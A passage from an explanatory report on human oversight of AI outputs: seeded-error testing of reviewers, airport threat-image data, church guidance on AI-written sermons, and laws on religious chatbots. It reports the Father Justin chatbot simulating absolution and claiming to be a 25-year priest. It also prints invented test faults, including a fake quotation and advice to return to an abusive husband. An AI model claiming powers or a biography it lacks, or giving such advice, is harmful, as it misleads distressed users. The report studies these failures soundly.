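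Reviewers should know that the office seeds errors but not which files contain them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors in everyday work. Small clues can give a seeded file away, such as a claimant's name the reviewer has seen before or a payslip in the wrong typeface. Since reviewers talk to each other, the office should retire a file once several of them have seen it.

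No seeded decision may reach a claimant. Someone other than the reviewers should keep a list of the seeded files, and the system should hold each one after the clerk's decision, whatever she decides. Fictional claims are safer than altered copies of live ones, because a letter sent by mistake won't stop a real person's benefit. If the office does alter a live file, it must promptly return the correct version to the queue.

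Finally, the office should report counts as well as percentages, including how many errors of each type the clerks caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. The report has to reach someone who can change the staffing or the software. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble with this when it tested airport screeners with false images of weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that individual airports were not submitting all their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software (GAO, 2016). According to GAO testimony, TSA officials also said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

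Seeding can only measure the types of error that someone thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also record defects found after review, their severity and how long they took to detect. A benefits office could do the same with errors found on appeal, though it would still miss those that nobody discovers.

### What airports have learned

Airport security has the most experience with seeded errors. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which typically adds images of weapons to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. After a screener correctly reports one, she examines the bag again without it. If she reports a threat that the system did not add, staff search the bag. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical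 laboratories must similarly process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million false images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The screeners found the item in 79% of those tests. Those who were better at spotting the false images were also better at finding the real items. The odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

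The scores were too high, however, because the screeners detected a larger share of the false images than of the real items. This may be partly because some false images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 false images, and about a third were unrealistic by those ratings. The screeners they interviewed described scenes such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

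This problem seems to affect the scores only slightly. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that weapons at an odd angle to the rest of the bag's contents were easier to spot. They calculated that removing this fault would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

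The evidence that seeded errors such as these false images measure a real skill is much stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Detection of the images rose over the four years at Buser's airport, which could reflect experience, training or better recruitment. But the screeners may also have come to recognise the images. The airport reported replacing at least 10% of them a year, so up to 90% could have stayed in use from one year to the next. Every screener saw false images, so there was no comparison group.

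Buser and colleagues also calculated how many false images a screener must see to be scored fairly. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data and using a large, representative library of threats.

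A benefits office that spreads 60 seeded errors over four clerks tests each one on only 15. If one clerk catches eight, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The office can use such a test to judge its review as a whole, but not to discipline an individual clerk.

The airport also could not tell from its data how often screeners raised false alarms. Screeners reject bags for oversized bottles or laptops that passengers forgot to take out, so rejecting a bag without a fake weapon isn't necessarily a mistake. Similarly, a clerk who rejects an output that the office did not tamper with may have found a real error. To measure false alarms, the office has to know which of its other outputs are correct.

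### A worked example

Suppose the benefits office tests its clerks on 1,200 refusals. It has seeded errors in 60 of them, and a specialist has confirmed that the other 1,140 are correct.

| | Clerks reject | Clerks approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Correct refusals | 57 | 1,083 | 1,140 |

The detection rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 67%. The interval is wide because 60 is a small number. The false alarm rate is 57 out of 1,140, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%.

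The specialist's check of the 1,140 is important because the false alarm rate depends on it. If 4% of them had been wrong and the clerks had caught 55% of those, about 25 of the 57 rejections would have been correct, and the true false alarm rate would be about 3%.

Suppose the software produces 10,000 refusals, of which 400 are wrong. The clerks catch 55% of the wrong refusals, or 220, and miss the other 180. They also reject 5% of the 9,600 correct refusals, or 480. If each wrongful rejection counts as one error, review has raised the total from 400 to 660. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, also warns that human intervention can make a system's results worse.

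But a missed wrong refusal may do much more harm than a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it. If the office considers the first mistake ten times as bad as the second, the verdict reverses.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that get through | 400 | 180 |
| Correct refusals that clerks reject | 0 | 480 |
| Total if all errors count equally | 400 | 660 |
| Total if a missed error counts ten times | 4,000 | 2,280 |

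If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, review reduces the harm by 43%. The clerks prevent 220 missed errors but wrongly reject 480 correct outputs, so review reduces harm only if a missed error is more than 480 ÷ 220, or about 2.2, times as bad as a wrongful rejection. At a detection rate of 42%, the bottom of the interval, this threshold rises to about 2.9. The uncertainty in the test therefore doesn't affect the conclusion at a ratio of ten to one, although it would at two and a half to one.

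The office should settle the weighting before it sees the results, so that it can't choose a number that makes its review look worthwhile. It should also repeat the calculation when the software improves. If only 1% of the refusals were wrong, the same clerks would catch 55 errors and wrongly reject 495 correct refusals. A missed error would then have to be more than nine times as bad as a wrongly rejected refusal for review to do more good than harm, so even at ten to one the benefit would be slight.

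These results also suggest a better procedure, in which a specialist checks every refusal the clerks reject. The clerks reject 700 of the 10,000 refusals, and fewer than a third of those rejections are right. At five minutes each, the specialist would need about 58 hours. At best, she would restore all 480 correct refusals that the clerks had rejected and leave only the 180 errors they missed. That would be better than no review even if all errors counted equally.

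All these figures depend on the clerks catching real errors as often as seeded ones. The airport results suggest that they would catch real errors somewhat less often.

### When there is no agreed answer

An employer whose recruiters review AI shortlists cannot score their choices in the same way, because competent recruiters may disagree about which applicant is better. Langer and colleagues give fairness as an example of the same difficulty, because no system can satisfy all of its several definitions at once.

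An expert panel can supply a substitute for the right answer. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists judged 280 pieces of AI-assisted research. They used a shared scoring guide and didn't know which version of the system had produced each piece. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.67 between pairs. Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

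κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge fails half the cases, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on about 83% of cases. They disagree on about one in six, so a reviewer who disagrees with one expert isn't necessarily wrong. An employer could score its recruiters only on cases where the panel was unanimous and report the others separately, but the score would then cover the easier cases. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, and *Beyond accuracy* acknowledges that the human labels it treats as correct are judgements.

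The panel should therefore find out which questions its members can answer consistently. When the 51 airport screeners rated the false images, their agreement on whether a weapon was in an implausible position was 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether its shape was distorted was 0.04, partly because hardly anyone saw any distortion, so a test that relied on those answers would measure almost nothing.

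An employer that cannot afford a panel can have two recruiters review the same shortlist separately. If they often disagree, an applicant's chances depend on who reads the application. High agreement is harder to interpret, because both recruiters may have followed the AI. *Beyond accuracy* similarly argues that agreement between AI models from the same family is not independent evidence that they are right.

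The employer can test how much the system's recommendations influence recruiters without knowing who the best applicant is. It could give the same fictional applications to two randomly chosen groups of recruiters, showing one group the recommendation "interview" and the other "reject". If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose to interview, the recommendation has shifted the result by 30 percentage points. That doesn't prove automation bias, since it is reasonable to give some weight to a system that is usually right. But a shift of 80 points would suggest that the recruiters contribute little judgement of their own.

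The simplest substitute is to test only checkable facts. The employer could plant a wrong employment date or a qualification the applicant never claimed, and a church could plant a misquoted verse in a sermon. *Known Good, Known Bad* calls for quoted evidence and fresh calculations to show where an output differs from the reference, which works well for errors like these. But recruiters who catch every wrong date may still approve a discriminatory shortlist, so the employer should report the result as a detection rate for factual errors only.

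## Reviewing AI-written sermons, prayers and devotional texts

A church could test its ministers with a misquoted verse, but most churches have no rules yet for using AI. In December 2025 the research firm Barna Group surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in the United States. *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* (Mbah, November 2026) reports that only 4% had an official AI policy at their church and 17% had informal guidance. The other 79% had neither, although 94% of the pastors agreed that churches should offer some guidance.

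### What pastors and congregations report

Most of these pastors already use AI, and only 13% never do, according to Barna's *New Research*. Half use it to generate ideas, 36% to research biblical or theological topics, and 24% to write or edit sermons. Barna says sermon writing with AI has nearly doubled since early 2024, but the earlier figure was the 12% of pastors who said they were comfortable using AI to write sermons. The two figures are a poor guide to growth because one measures comfort and the other measures use.

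ChurchTechToday reports a much higher number from an annual survey, in which 64% of preachers used AI for sermon preparation in both 2025 and 2026, up from 43% in 2024. Preparation is broader than writing, since it includes research such as checking historical dates, and the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of pastor.

The surveys agree more closely about rules for AI. Exponential's *Your Church Needs an AI Policy, and Here’s How To Start* (2026) reports that 9% of churches in the same annual survey had a formal AI policy. Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* puts the share with AI guidelines at 5%. Barna did its research with Gloo and Pushpay, which sell technology to churches, so the figures on use call for some caution.

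AI appeals to clergy partly because it can save time on sermons. "It's like a mini research paper you have to prepare every week," a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina said in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). The weekly deadline also leaves little time to check AI drafts carefully.

Christianity Today (2026) reported that 44% of American Protestant churchgoers saw nothing wrong with pastors using AI to prepare sermons, while 43% disagreed. Yet Mbah reports that 58% of practising Christians in Barna's research felt positive about AI writing sermons, compared with 27% of pastors. Churchgoers would presumably be less supportive of AI writing a sermon than of AI helping to prepare one, so the higher Barna figure probably comes from the wording of the question or from who answered. Because these surveys may not reflect the views of a particular congregation,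 ministers will need to ask their own members.

All these figures are self-reported, so they can't be used to estimate how many mistakes a minister catches in an AI draft. Applying the findings on pilots, clinicians and recruiters to clergy is an extrapolation. A minister probably knows the Bible much better than Skitka's students knew flight instruments, which should help her. But she often works alone, and because she wrote the prompt, the draft will tend to make the point she already wanted to make.

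### The AI Act's rule on published text

The closest legal rule in Europe is Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires deployers to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under recital 134, the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including its review. The rule has no exemption for religious bodies.

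The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, explain each condition but do not bind the courts. The current version is on the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November.

A text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. A message to a small prayer group on a messaging app or a memo to church staff does not count. Informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest are those that concern society at large and merit public debate, such as politics, fundamental rights, public health and cultural developments.

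The European Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. An organisation can rely on editorial control instead if a responsible editor actually exercises it and has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance.

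Checking spelling and grammar is not enough, and neither is having an editorial policy, running the text through another AI system or approving it after a glance. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, would have failed this test, as would a minister who only corrects the punctuation in a chatbot's article about assisted dying before posting it on the church website.

Any substantive change an AI makes after sign-off cancels the exception. Suppose an editor approves a bishop's article on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the communications officer asks a chatbot to shorten it for the website. The approval no longer covers the text, though the editor can presumably restore the exception by reviewing the shortened version.

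The publisher should also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, for example in a website's legal notice or on the imprint page of a booklet. If a diocese's staff use the AI system on its behalf, the diocese is the deployer, not the individual employee. The rule can also apply to an American ministry that directs its articles at readers in the EU.

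Because text that meets these conditions needs no label, its readers may never learn that software wrote it. Lawmakers have in effect accepted review as a substitute for disclosure. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, but if she approves the text without checking it, readers get neither a meaningful review nor a label. A church that relies on the exception would be wise to keep the AI draft, the reviewer's changes and a list of the sources she consulted, so it can prove that a review took place.

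Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Publishers who would rather label their texts can use an optional EU icon, which the European Commission offers in three versions. A small parish that rarely writes about public affairs may well find it easier to label a text than to prove that someone reviewed it.

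### A psalm meditation, a bishop's statement and a spoken sermon

The Commission's examples for this rule include newspaper summaries, storm warnings and fantasy novels, but no religious texts. The answers below are therefore interpretations, and an authority or a court could disagree with them.

Suppose a parish posts an AI-written meditation on Psalm 42. Anyone can read the page, so the parish has published it. But a reflection on sadness and hope in prayer hardly calls for public debate, and the Commission does not name religion among its topics of public interest, so the parish probably doesn't need to label the text. The answer changes if the meditation advises people with depression to replace their medication with prayer, because it then concerns public health. The Commission gives a similar example, a lifestyle article about the effects of diets on a disease.

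A bishop's statement on migration, posted on the diocesan website, is a much clearer case. It gives the public an opinion on a disputed political question, so if a chatbot wrote it, the diocese must either label it or meet both conditions of the exception. It would not be enough for the bishop to read it for tone. If the draft claims that asylum applications doubled last year, someone has to check the official statistics, and someone who knows the church's social teaching should check how the draft presents it.

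The same goes for translations. If the bishop writes the statement himself and AI translates it into Polish, a competent Polish speaker should review the translation. The Commission gives a reviewed translation as an example that meets the conditions.

A sermon that a minister only preaches aloud is probably outside the rule, even if a chatbot wrote every word and the subject is migration. The rule, in Article 50(4), covers published text, and the Commission describes the audience for that text as readers. If the parish later posts the script online, it becomes published text, and the parish has to ask whether it informs the public on a matter of public interest. A recording in a synthetic imitation of the minister's voice would fall under the separate duty to disclose deepfakes.

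The rule therefore covers a bishop's occasional political statement more clearly than the texts believers hear and read every week. Religious bodies decide what clergy may do with those texts.

### What religious bodies ask of clergy

The best-known instruction comes from Pope Leo XIV (2026), who in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* asked priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". A homily is the sermon at Mass, usually on the day's Bible readings. Leo compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use. He also argued that a true homily shares the faith, that AI will never be able to do this, and that people want to see their own priest's faith and his experience of having known and loved Christ.

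None of these reasons is about factual mistakes, so a priest could check every verse and quotation in an AI draft and still be doing what Leo warned against.

The warning's scope is less clear. *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (Mares, 2026) describes a closed-door session in which the Pope answered questions from clergy. He phrased his request as an invitation, so it is pastoral advice, not church law. He also spoke of preparing homilies, which could include asking a chatbot for a parable's historical background, but his reasons apply far better to having the chatbot write the homily.

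Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* has more formal authority, since an encyclical is one of the weightiest kinds of papal letter. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), published on 25 May, describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the conditions of industrial workers, which suggests that he considers AI a social change of similar importance. The February address is a better starting point for a priest who wants Leo XIV's specific advice about homilies.

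Catholic canon law already requires a form of review for some devotional texts. Nobody may publish a prayer book for the faithful without permission from the local bishop or another authorised official. The rule applies however the text was produced, so a parish would probably need permission to publish a booklet of AI-written prayers.

Many Protestant churches leave such decisions to the congregation, and their pastors disagree about how formal the rules should be. In Barna's survey, 45% wanted a written policy and 49% thought informal guidelines were enough. Mbah also reports advice from two Protestant leaders. The author Carey Nieuwhof told pastors to write the first draft themselves, adding that "if you are uncomfortable disclosing how you use AI, you are overusing it". Sharon Hodde Miller, co-pastor of a church in North Carolina, urged preachers to acknowledge the sources and influences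 behind their sermons.

Nieuwhof's test is easy to remember, but it depends on the pastor's conscience, so a pastor with no qualms about reading out a chatbot's sermon passes it. Disclosing the use of AI also doesn't correct a false quotation, so a church needs rules about checking as well as disclosure.

His advice about the first draft has a practical benefit as well as the spiritual one he had in mind. A minister who has already worked out what she thinks the passage means can compare the AI's suggestions with her own reading. Her draft works as a cognitive forcing measure, although the evidence for such measures is mixed.

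A policy for a small church could fit on one page. It would list the kinds of text that AI may help with, name the person who reads each kind before the church uses it, and state what that person checks and what the church tells its members about its use of AI. It should also forbid staff to give an AI tool anything a parishioner has told them in confidence, since a prayer request can reveal a person's illness as well as their religion.

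### Reviewing one devotional

Suppose a Lutheran church sends its members a short devotional every morning. A chatbot has drafted one on forgiveness, and someone has planted four faults in it to test the review.

| Fault | Words in the draft | Who could catch it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted verse | "Love bears all things, forgives all things, hopes all things, endures all things" | Any careful reader with a Bible | Compare it with the named translation |
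| Invented quotation | Dietrich Bonhoeffer wrote that "forgiveness is a door only the wounded can open" | Anyone with access to his works | Trace it to a book and page |
| Claim contrary to Lutheran teaching | "We earn God's forgiveness by forgiving others" | A pastor or trained lay teacher | Compare it with the church's confession of faith |
| Unsafe advice | "If your husband hurts you, forgive him and go home. Your patience will change him" | Someone trained to respond to domestic abuse | Ask what a reader in danger might do next |

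The draft devotional on forgiveness quotes 1 Corinthians 13:7 as "forgives all things", where several English translations have "believes all things". The wrong word suits the theme better than the right one, so a reader who half remembers the verse could easily miss the mistake. A volunteer with a Bible, or software that compares the exact words, can find it in a minute. The draft has to name its translation, though, because the New International Version words the whole verse differently, and a volunteer who checks a correct quotation against it may report an error that isn't there.

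The Bonhoeffer quotation takes longer to check. If it were real, the reviewer could confirm it by finding the page, but to prove that he never wrote it, she would have to search everything he published, his letters and all the translations. Websites that collect quotations are little help because they copy from each other. The sensible rule is to delete any quotation that nobody can trace, without waiting for proof that it is false. This will occasionally remove a genuine one, which does little harm to a devotional.

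A reader who knows the tradition needs to check the sentence about earning forgiveness. In the Augsburg Confession of 1530, the main Lutheran statement of belief, forgiveness comes through faith, not merit. A volunteer might still find the sentence biblical, since Jesus warns in Matthew's Gospel that God will not forgive those who refuse to forgive others. The pastor should distinguish that warning from the claim that people earn forgiveness.

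Religious bodies also differ on what counts as an error. A line asking Mary to pray for the reader would be normal in a Catholic devotional but an error in most Protestant ones. A publisher that tests its reviewers therefore needs an answer key from teachers in its own tradition. A mosque could run a similar test with a saying wrongly attributed to Muhammad, which an imam would look for in the hadith collections, the recorded reports of what the Prophet said and did.

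A good theologian may miss the unsafe advice. The church teaches forgiveness and values patience in marriage, so a reader who checks only doctrine might take the passage for a clumsy statement of something true. Someone trained to respond to domestic abuse would think of a woman reading it the morning after her husband beat her, and of what could happen if she follows it. The draft should explain that forgiving a violent husband does not oblige her to live with him or trust him, and should give the number of a local domestic abuse service.

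Deleting the two sentences would not fully solve the problem. If the rest of the devotional tells everyone to forgive without limit and makes no exception for danger, it could still push the same woman in the same direction. A reviewer checking the draft line by line would find nothing to mark, because no sentence in it would be false. The reviewer is more likely to notice the missing exception if she has asked, before opening the draft, whom a text on this subject might hurt. The church could also print the helpline number under every devotional.

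One person could make all four checks, but she would need more than sound theology and her own knowledge. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a pastor reading alone has an 80% chance of catching the misquoted verse, 40% for the quotation, 95% for the doctrine and 60% for the unsafe advice. If the chances are independent, she will catch all four only about 18% of the time. If she looks up every verse and quotation, and a colleague trained in domestic abuse also reads the draft, the chances might rise to 95% for the first three and 90% for the advice. They would then catch all four about 77% of the time.

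A total score would also hide whether the reviewer caught the most important error, the dangerous advice. A reviewer who misses it but finds the wrong word in Corinthians, the false quotation and the doctrinal error has a detection rate of 75%, yet would have let the advice go to everyone on the list. The church should report that error separately and have someone check for it first. As with any seeded error, the church must not send out the faulty version.

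If the checks take 20 minutes per devotional, a daily devotional needs about 122 hours of review a year, and a weekly one about 17. A chatbot can produce the daily version at almost no cost, so the reviewer's time limits how often a church can publish. A church with only 20 hours of reviewer time a year should publish weekly.

Prayers need a reader who knows the people they are written for. They contain few facts to look up, but a prayer can be badly wrong for the people who hear it. A chatbot asked for a baptism prayer might give thanks for the child's mother and father when the father died in the spring. A theologian from another town would miss this mistake, which anyone who knew the family would notice at once. The church could avoid it by giving the chatbot the family's details, but would then have to consider their privacy.

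The minister who prompts a chatbot for a sermon is often the only person who checks the result. Two ministers from neighbouring churches could read each other's drafts, but each should look up the quotations herself and not assume that the other has done so.

### Must a sermon come from the preacher?

A sermon could pass all of these checks and still be unacceptable to the many believers who think preaching must come from the preacher's own prayer and study. A reviewer cannot find this fault in the text, because it lies in how the sermon was produced. This is Leo's main concern. Christianity Today reports that 58% of evangelical pastors and 51% of mainline Protestant pastors raised a similar one, that God shares his Word through people and AI is not a person. Miller also warned against judging a sermon only by whether it is accurate or helps its listeners, because Christians value integrity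 at least as much as the outcome.

One reply is that preachers have always borrowed, taking historical background and whole lines of argument from commentaries. In the sixteenth century the Church of England issued official sermons for its clergy to read aloud. Augustine had accepted a similar practice more than a thousand years earlier in *On Christian Doctrine*, his guide to interpreting and teaching the Bible. He thought preachers who speak well but cannot compose could memorise and deliver what someone else had written wisely, provided they did so without deception.

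If Augustine was right, a preacher need not be the author of her sermon. But his condition about deception is a problem for a minister who lets her congregation believe she wrote a chatbot's text. She can solve this by telling them that a chatbot wrote it. Crediting the people whose work the chatbot drew on is harder, because the chatbot may not identify them. Christianity Daily reports that 51% of church leaders in a Barna and Pushpay study were very concerned about plagiarism and "compromised message integrity".

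A borrowed sermon also differs from a generated one in that its writer presumably believed it. A minister who reads it aloud passes on another person's faith, whereas nobody may have believed or even considered a chatbot's draft before she opened it. A defender of AI could answer that she supplies the belief herself when she studies the draft, prays about it and keeps only what she can honestly affirm. People do something similar when they pray the Lord's Prayer, which none of them wrote.

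That answer works for a minister who does this, but not for one who prints the draft on Sunday morning, even though both may preach the same words. The objection is therefore strongest when the minister has done the least with the text, which is also when the review is likely to be poor.

It also applies to some texts more than others. Churches write many prayers for other people to use, and readers of a daily devotional may not know who wrote it. A congregation listening to its own minister is more likely to expect to hear her own convictions. The pastors in Barna's survey were somewhat more positive about AI writing prayers (37%) than sermons (27%), which fits this distinction, although the figures don't include their reasons.

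Leo's comparison with a muscle suggests that writing sermons helps ministers catch errors in AI drafts. Like a pilot who seldom flies by hand, a minister who edits chatbot drafts for ten years and never writes a sermon might lose some of her skill at interpreting a passage, and then be less able to notice when a draft misreads it. The surveys don't test this, but a church can easily guard against it by asking its ministers to write some of their sermons without AI.

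## Overseeing chatbots that give spiritual counsel

When a widower asks a chatbot at midnight whether his unbaptised wife is in hell, nobody can approve the reply before he reads it. He may be the only person who sees the chatbot's replies during the conversation.

The user is therefore the reviewer, but he is badly placed to check the answer. He has no second source on the screen, and he probably asked because he didn't know the answer. If he believes a false statement about his church's teaching, he makes an error of commission. If the chatbot never suggests ringing a priest and he doesn't think of it himself, he makes an error of omission. The experiments on automation bias tested people doing a task, so their results may not carry over to someone grieving or praying. However, distress and a chatbot character with religious authority both seem likely to make him less critical.

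### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, an American non-profit that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched an AI priest called Father Justin in April 2024. The character answered questions using the organisation's library of articles and talks. According to National Catholic Reporter, Catholic Answers described his manner as "authoritative yet approachable" in its launch announcement and said it was confident that nobody would mistake the AI for a human being.

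The Pillar's *I just have to take my lumps* reports that a journalist found many of the chatbot Father Justin's answers correct. But when the journalist asked it to hear a confession, it simulated one, including a penance and the words of absolution, the formal forgiveness of sins that only a priest can give. It also approved baptising a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, although Catholic baptism requires water. According to its replies, Father Justin had been a priest for 25 years and belonged to the Diocese of Assisi.

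Catholic Answers reacted quickly. The chatbot launched on 23 April, according to Christian (2024) in *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*. By about 5 p.m. the next day, the priest character had stopped answering. It returned a few hours later as "Justin", without the title "Father" and dressed in an ordinary shirt. Catholic Review reports that the organisation also fixed the absolution fault, and people who asked for absolution again learned that the AI could not administer the sacrament.

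Jon Sorensen, the chief operating officer, told The Pillar that thousands of people had tried the chatbot over six months before its release. Chris Costello, the IT director, told Christian that development took four or five months, so at least one of these figures is imprecise. Costello's team also tested it with questions from callers to the organisation's radio show and judged the answers accurate. Yet the president admits in *Just “Justin” for Now*, a statement about the change, that nobody had expected a user to seek absolution from "a computer graphic" (Check, 2024).

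The radio questions help explain the gap. Callers ask the show's hosts what Catholics believe, but they don't ask the hosts to forgive their sins. Catholic Answers invited that request by presenting the software as a priest, and testing it with a thousand more radio questions would probably not have exposed the fault. Sorensen concluded, correctly, that even a year of testing leaves holes, but anyone who had listed what people ask of priests would have put confession near the top.

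Clergy and chaplains are well placed to write such a list. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) describes a study in which chaplains who support students built and tried their own chatbots. This is a sensible way to draw on chaplains' experience before the public uses such chatbots.

### The AI Jesus in Lucerne

St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, used an even bolder character, an AI Jesus, but kept people involved. For two months in 2024, visitors could sit in a confessional and talk to it on a screen behind the lattice. The Immersive Realities Research Lab's *Deus in machina* presents the project as an art installation meant to start discussion about the limits of technology in religion. Marco Schmid, the chapel theologian who led it, warned in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2024) that some answers would be wrong and that the machine was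 not a religious authority.

*Deus in Machina*, the makers' account by Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, describes how the AI Jesus worked. Software turned the visitor's speech into text, looked up related Bible passages and passed both to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to act as Jesus Christ and a "pastoral mediator". After a set number of exchanges, the AI Jesus ended with a prayer or blessing, and the system reset for the next visitor.

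Most of the safeguards protected visitors' privacy. Visitors learned from staff and written notices that this was not a confession and that they should not identify themselves. They heard a statement about data processing and had to press a button to consent, or the system shut off. A filter removed certain classes of words, such as names, from what they said. Church staff were on hand, and a theologian was often there to talk to visitors.

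The replies had much less protection. Haslbauer and colleagues tested changes to the instructions by playing the part of a visitor, but they describe the exact content of the final replies as "uncontrolled". Haslbauer said the team had used no specific safeguards because GPT-4o handled controversial topics fairly well, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. He presumably meant safeguards on content, since the team had taken measures to protect privacy. The theologian could correct a bad reply only if he overheard the conversation or the visitor told him about it.

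Visitors had about 900 conversations with the installation in 59 days, or roughly 15 a day. One person could have spoken to nearly every visitor, but a popular app would have too many users for that.

Visitors raised loneliness, the afterlife, war and sexual abuse in the Church. Nearly 300 filled in a questionnaire, and 60% of them felt religiously or spiritually stimulated, according to stol.it's *Mit dem KI-Jesus im Beichtstuhl*. heise's *Art experiment* reports that two thirds had a spiritual experience, which may be a looser version of the same result. Visitors who were moved by the conversation may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. The figures also don't show whether the advice was sound, since visitors can be moved by bad advice.

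Some visitors complained that replies were shallow or in the wrong language. Schmid told blue News that the answers came "like a cannon", without pauses, whereas a pastor might have stayed silent for a while. But an autistic woman told Schmid she found the AI Jesus easier to talk to than other people.

### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that users are told they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but there is no exception for religion.

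Father Justin would probably have met this standard, because Catholic Answers presented it as an AI app and, Sorensen said, put disclaimers "all over it". Its critics knew it was software but objected that it acted as if it had a priest's powers, which Article 50(1) does not address. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover this either, because advice about prayer is not a decision about the user's rights.

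Illinois restricts AI therapy much more severely. Its 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with their clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The Act exempts "religious counseling", which it defines narrowly as counselling "provided by clergy members, pastoral counselors, or other religious leaders" acting within their religious duties. The service must also be explicitly faith-based, and nobody may present it as therapy or clinical care. On a plain reading, a chatbot's own counsel does not qualify, because a chatbot is not a religious leader. A church could argue that its pastor provides the counselling through the chatbot, but that argument is weak if the pastor never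 sees the conversations.

A chatbot needs the exemption only if it provides therapy, which the Act defines as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". An app that explains the Psalms doesn't do this, but one that advertises relief from depression through prayer probably does, whether or not it calls itself Christian.

Many conversations will fall between these two examples. According to *Religiöse Chatbots boomen*, a co-founder of Bible Chat, a popular religious app, said users bring psychological and emotional problems as well as money and work troubles. The Act also exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether a reply written for one distressed person counts as "materials".

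The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. A Jesus character that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it the next day fits this definition well, and the law has no religious exemption. The law probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only answers questions about church law, and it probably wouldn't cover the Lucerne installation, which retained no memory of past visitors.

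If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must clearly disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York passed a similar law earlier in 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes.

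| Chatbot | AI Act, Article 50(1) | Illinois therapy law | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about church law | Disclose AI unless obvious | Outside | Probably outside |
| Plays Jesus and remembers the user | Disclose AI unless obvious | Outside if it offers no therapy | Probably covered |
| Promises to relieve depression through prayer | Disclose AI unless obvious | Probably banned | Covered if it can sustain a relationship |

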